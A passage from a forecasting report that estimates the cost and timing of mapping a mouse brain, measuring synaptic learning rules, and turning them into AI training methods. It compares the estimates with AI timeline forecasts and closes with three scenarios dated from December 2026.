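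This is real progress, but it doesn't show that costs will fall 100-fold. The eightfold gain applies only to neurons that carried the barcodes, and the comparison was with single-colour light microscopy, not with PATHFINDER working on electron microscope images. The sample was also only 0.01 cubic millimetres, and a mouse brain is 50,000 times larger. Payne planned to increase the volume about tenfold each year. At that rate, a 50,000-fold increase would take about 4.7 years, so E11 Bio would reach a whole mouse brain in the middle of 2030 if it met its target every year.

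The company Zetta AI is working on the problem with electron microscopy. Sebastian Seung's laboratory at Princeton, which helped build the fly and MICrONS maps, has closed its own image-analysis effort and handed the task to the company, according to the lab's *Welcome to the Connectomic Era*. The goal is to scale the software up to a mouse brain and beyond, but the announcement gives no date.

| Source | Target | When | Cost |
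|---|---|---|---|
| Wellcome | Whole mouse map | 2033–2038 | About $8–22 billion with manual proofreading |
| Payne | Whole mouse map | By the end of 2029 | About a hundredth of Wellcome's figure |
| Schons | Whole mouse map | About five years of work | $100 million, or "low hundreds of millions" for the first |
| Marblestone and Payne | Whole mouse map | "Near future" | Nearer $30 million |
| Schons, on the NIH programme | One thirtieth of a mouse brain, then the infrastructure for a whole one | 2028, then 2033 | $150 million for the programme |

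The most optimistic estimates come from people who are developing the methods or seeking money to use them. Recent schedules have also tended to slip. Schons expected a zebrafish map with matching brain activity in 2026, but in September Januszewski and Jain still described a fully proofread zebrafish map as upcoming. Funding cuts could also delay the work. Zimmer (2025) reported in The New York Times that the US government had cut the NIH brain programme's budget by 40 percent and then by another 20 percent, which together leave 48 percent of the original.

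Payne and colleagues say that nobody has traced neurons through a block of sliced tissue at least one millimetre long on every side, and a mouse brain would require about 500 such blocks. Payne estimates that storing the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, so software would have to process and compress the images as they arrived.

A complete map seems more likely to arrive between 2033 and 2041 than by 2030. Later maps should come faster, because the microscopes and software would already exist. Schons expects each later map to cost tens of millions of dollars. Their speed and cost matter a great deal for research on learning, which needs more than one map because it has to compare trained animals with untrained ones.

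A map of a human brain is much further away. Schons estimates, by simple extrapolation, that the first one would cost about $100 billion. But a mouse would probably be enough to find the learning rules of mammalian cortex, so the rest of the work needn't wait for a human map.

### The price of measuring learning rules

No comparable plan exists for learning rules, partly because nobody knows how many measurements it would take to find them. The LessWrong memo estimates the cost of different numbers of measurements. For each one, researchers would grow a neuron of a known type in a dish, stimulate it in a set pattern and chemical environment, wait for a set time, preserve it and read out the molecules at its synapses. Materials and imaging would cost about $30 to $100 per measurement, excluding equipment.

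| Measurements | Microscopes | Approximate total cost for a one-year programme |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | $5 million |
| 1 million | 60 | $100 million |
| 10 million | 600 | $0.5–1 billion |
| 100 million | 6,000 | $5–10 billion |

A simple count shows how quickly the numbers grow. Suppose there are 100 types of neuron, and researchers test each with 100 patterns of stimulation, in 10 chemical environments, at 10 moments afterwards. That makes:

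100 · 100 · 10 · 10 = 1 million measurements

This covers each combination only once. Biological measurements are noisy, and repeating each one 100 times would bring the total to 100 million measurements and the cost to $5–10 billion. If the learning rule also depends on which type of neuron sends the signal, even more measurements are needed.

Good hypotheses could make most of these combinations unnecessary. The hippocampal experiments by Milstein and colleagues, for example, needed only 13 neurons. A programme of a million measurements makes more sense for checking how widely a known rule applies than for finding the rule.

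Time limits this work more than money does. Neurons grown from stem cells need one to three months before their synapses work properly. If each round of experiments took three months of growth and another month of stimulation, imaging and analysis, a laboratory could finish three rounds a year. A question that needed ten rounds, each designed using the results of the last, would take more than three years. A larger budget would buy more dishes for each round but wouldn't make the neurons grow faster.

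Neurons in a dish also have no behaviour to improve. Experiments on them can show how a synapse responds to a burst of dopamine, but not what makes dopamine neurons fire in a living animal or what teaching signal the cortex uses in place of a climbing fibre. Identifying teaching signals will take experiments like the one in which Francioni and colleagues let mice control a pattern on a screen.

Those experiments have progressed at a moderate pace. It took six years to get from the discovery of behavioural timescale plasticity in 2017 to more direct tests of the synapses involved in 2023, and that work covered only one learning rule in one brain area.

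Maps can shorten the process when theorists already have a good idea of the learning rule. Januszewski and Jain describe a Columbia-led study, published in September 2026, that mapped part of the elephantnose fish's hindbrain. The team combined the map with other information about plasticity to build what they call the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain so far. They needed only a small piece of one brain, and the case was also favourable because the circuit resembles the cerebellum, which theorists have studied since 1969.

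### From a rule to a training method

An engineer with a formula for a learning rule could probably test it in weeks. The test could resemble that of Kunin and colleagues, who trained a standard image-recognition network with six different rules. Building a competitive AI system around the rule would take longer, because it might need a different architecture, different goals or a starting network that resembles a newborn brain. A reasonable guess is one to three years if the rule runs well on existing chips, but it could easily take five if the rule needs new ones.

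The brain's learning rule could also well work no better on computers than backpropagation does, in which case this last job would end quickly without a useful result.

### Forecasts of emulation and of the algorithm

Byrnes expects someone to discover the brain's core learning algorithm "probably within 25 years", though he isn't overwhelmingly confident. He wrote this in connection with his 2025 essay on sudden AI progress, so he means by about 2050. He thinks the algorithm is fairly simple and general. He argues that it can't depend much on specialised machinery for particular subjects, because people can learn rocket engineering, and nothing like that existed when the human brain evolved. He doesn't expect anyone to understand the entire brain until after superintelligence, because that would include details such as which muscles to contract to vomit.

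His 25-year forecast covers a discovery by anyone. AI researchers could find the algorithm without new brain data, so the forecast isn't an estimate of how long the neuroscience will take.

Schons's forecasts are for whole brain emulation. He estimates that a good model of a fly or larval zebrafish brain would take three to eight years and cost about $100 million. If that succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse model in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic and says that costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse model could take ten more years and the human one 20 to 50 more.

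A May 2026 article from the Allen Institute gives the same three to eight years for flies and zebrafish, and "a few decades" for humans. It adds little independent support, because it describes the report that Schons led and quotes one of his co-authors. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon, a start-up, plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years. That seems very unlikely to produce a faithful copy, since no one has a wiring map of a mouse brain.

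Neuroscientists as a group expect a much longer wait. For *What are memories made of?* (2025), Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie asked 312 of them when they expected emulation of different animals to succeed.

| Brain | Schons, optimistic | Schons, with his extra years | Median in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | No date | No date | About 2045 |
| Mouse | 2030s | 2040s | About 2065 |
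| Human | Late 2040s | Late 2060s to late 2090s | About 2125 |

Schons has studied the methods and costs in far more detail than most of the neuroscientists surveyed, and many of them may not have followed how quickly tracing software has improved. But his dates assume that each earlier stage succeeds, whereas the survey respondents can allow for failure at any stage. The worm is another reason for caution, because researchers have had its wiring map since 1986 and the typical respondent expected an emulation to come almost 60 years after the map.

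Neither set of dates applies directly to learning rules, because a team could build an emulation with fixed synapses without knowing those rules. Schons, however, lists plasticity among the necessary parts. By his standard, researchers would need a working account of how a mouse's synapses change by the time they finished the mouse model.

The survey also asked what must be preserved in a brain for its memories to survive. About 70 percent of the respondents agreed that long-term memories depend mainly on the pattern and strength of connections, not on molecular detail. Yet their median estimate of the chance that anyone could extract a memory from a static picture of a brain's structure was only about 40 percent. The same picture should be even less likely to reveal how the brain learned what it remembers, because different learning rules can produce the same connections.

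### Whether AI overtakes this work or speeds it up

Forecasts for AI itself differ by more than a decade. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately and greatly slow development. In a debate Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation.

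These are different milestones, and full automation is harder to reach. The forecasts are easier to compare for AI that beats human experts at nearly everything. The AI Futures Project gives a 35 to 65 percent chance of this before 2028, while Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance before 2029 of an intelligence explosion that leads to such AI.

If the AI Futures Project is right, AI will reach human ability before the neuroscience is finished. Even Payne's target for a mouse map is 2029, two years after the project's 2027 date, and a map is only one part of the work. Brain data might still help make AI cheaper to train, but developers would no longer need it to reach human ability. If progress is closer to Erdil's median forecast, researchers could have a mouse map and several more learning rules years before AI reaches that level.

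AI that can do research would also speed up the neuroscience. Jain and Lichtman argue that AI will drive much of the further progress in brain mapping, and it has already removed most of the proofreading. It could also design experiments, and search for learning rules that fit recordings. How much time this saves depends on how much of the work happens outside a computer. Take a project that would need nine years of proofreading and analysis and three years of work with animals and tissue. If AI makes the first part 50 times faster, the total is:

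9/50 + 3 ≈ 3.2 years

Making the analysis another 50 times faster would save only about two more months. For this reason, Schons is sceptical of very large gains. He points out that brain mapping involves dozens of steps that depend on one another, many limited by chemistry, and that some laboratory skills take years to learn.

Several steps would stay slow no matter how skilled the researchers were. Mice took about two weeks to learn the virtual corridors and the screen task. Each block of tissue for expansion microscopy needs four or five days of processing, by the memo's estimate, and neurons in a dish take months to mature. Laboratories can run many of these steps in parallel, and twelve times as many microscopes could, in principle, do a year's imaging in a month. But researchers can't design an experiment around a result they don't have yet, so a long chain of discoveries takes time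 even with unlimited equipment.

Simulation might avoid some of the waiting, because researchers could model the molecules in a single synapse and watch how it changes without growing anything. The memo's estimate for one simulated measurement is $20,000 to $2 million, compared with $30 to $100 for one in a dish. A simulation shows every moment instead of only the last, so it might be worth 10 to 100 ordinary measurements. Even in the most favourable case, the equivalent of one ordinary measurement would cost $20,000/100 = $200, which is still more than in a dish. Better algorithms could make simulation cheaper than the dish, and AI may be very good at improving algorithms. Researchers would still need laboratory tests to show that the simulations included the right molecules.

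Recording activity is likely to remain a bottleneck in collecting data from a whole mammalian brain. Schons compares five neurons sampled 200 times a second in the 1980s with a million sampled 20 times a second today, a 20,000-fold increase in total samples per second in about 40 years. Sampling all 70 million neurons of a mouse 200 times a second would take a further 700-fold increase, or another 26 years at the same rate of growth. It could take longer because light doesn't reach the deeper parts of the brain. But simulated tests by Nayebi and colleagues suggest that several hundred well-chosen neurons might be enough to tell some learning rules apart.

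### Three scenarios

The ranges below are this report's own estimates. They give the number of years from December 2026 until engineers have tested the main learning rules of mouse cortex in a serious AI system. They assume steady funding, AI that automates most analysis but little laboratory work, and rules simple enough to write down. If its scenario is correct, each range should have about an 80 percent chance of containing the true number.

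**Targeted experiments suffice.** In this scenario, the cortex uses the same few learning rules across its areas, and researchers can find the teaching signals with existing tools. Researchers took about six years to work out behavioural timescale plasticity. Laboratories can study several kinds of synapse at once, but they have to know a teaching signal before they can test a rule that uses it, so the work may take one or two rounds of six years. That makes 6 to 12 years, plus 1 to 3 for engineering.

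**A mouse map with matched recordings is needed.** In this scenario, teaching signals travel by routes that researchers can find only by tracing them, or the rules vary so much between areas that small studies miss the pattern. A first map takes 6 to 14 years. Researchers then need 3 to 8 years to record, map and compare trained animals and to test their findings by controlling neurons, followed by 1 to 3 years of engineering. The early work could go faster if smaller maps answered the main questions. Wellcome recommends mapping many small volumes of mouse brain with matching activity or molecular labels, alongside the whole-brain map.

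**Molecular detail is needed.** Synapses that look the same and receive the same signals change differently because their receptors and other proteins differ. Schons warns that an accurate model of a neuron might need hundreds of molecular labels. E11 Bio stained for 23 targets in seven rounds, with at most six per round. At that rate, 200 targets would take at least 34 rounds on the same piece of tissue, and researchers would have to show that the tissue survives. In this scenario, developing such methods might take 5 to 10 years, mapping and recording brains with them 8 to 18, and working out the rules 3 to 8. Engineering might take another 2 to 5 years, because rules this complicated would be harder to simplify.

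| Scenario | Years from December 2026 | Approximate dates | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted experiments suffice | 7–15 | 2034–2042 | 50% |
| A mouse map with matched recordings is needed | 10–25 | 2037–2052 | 30% |
| Molecular detail is needed | 18–41 | 2045–2068 | 20% |

The probabilities are also rough judgements. Targeted experiments get the largest share because they have produced nearly all the firm results about learning rules so far. Their share is not larger because the source of the cortex's teaching signals is still unknown, and a wiring map could answer that kind of question. Molecular detail gets a substantial share because calcium has opposite effects on synapses in the cerebellum and the cortex, which no one could have predicted from a wiring map.

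Together, these figures give a median of about 14 years, or roughly 2040. Erdil's median for full automation is the same, so on his view brain research has a close to even chance of finding the algorithm in time to matter for AI. On the AI Futures Project's view, full automation comes much sooner. That would speed up the neuroscience, perhaps cutting each six-year round of experiments to one or two years, most of it spent training animals and waiting for cells to grow.
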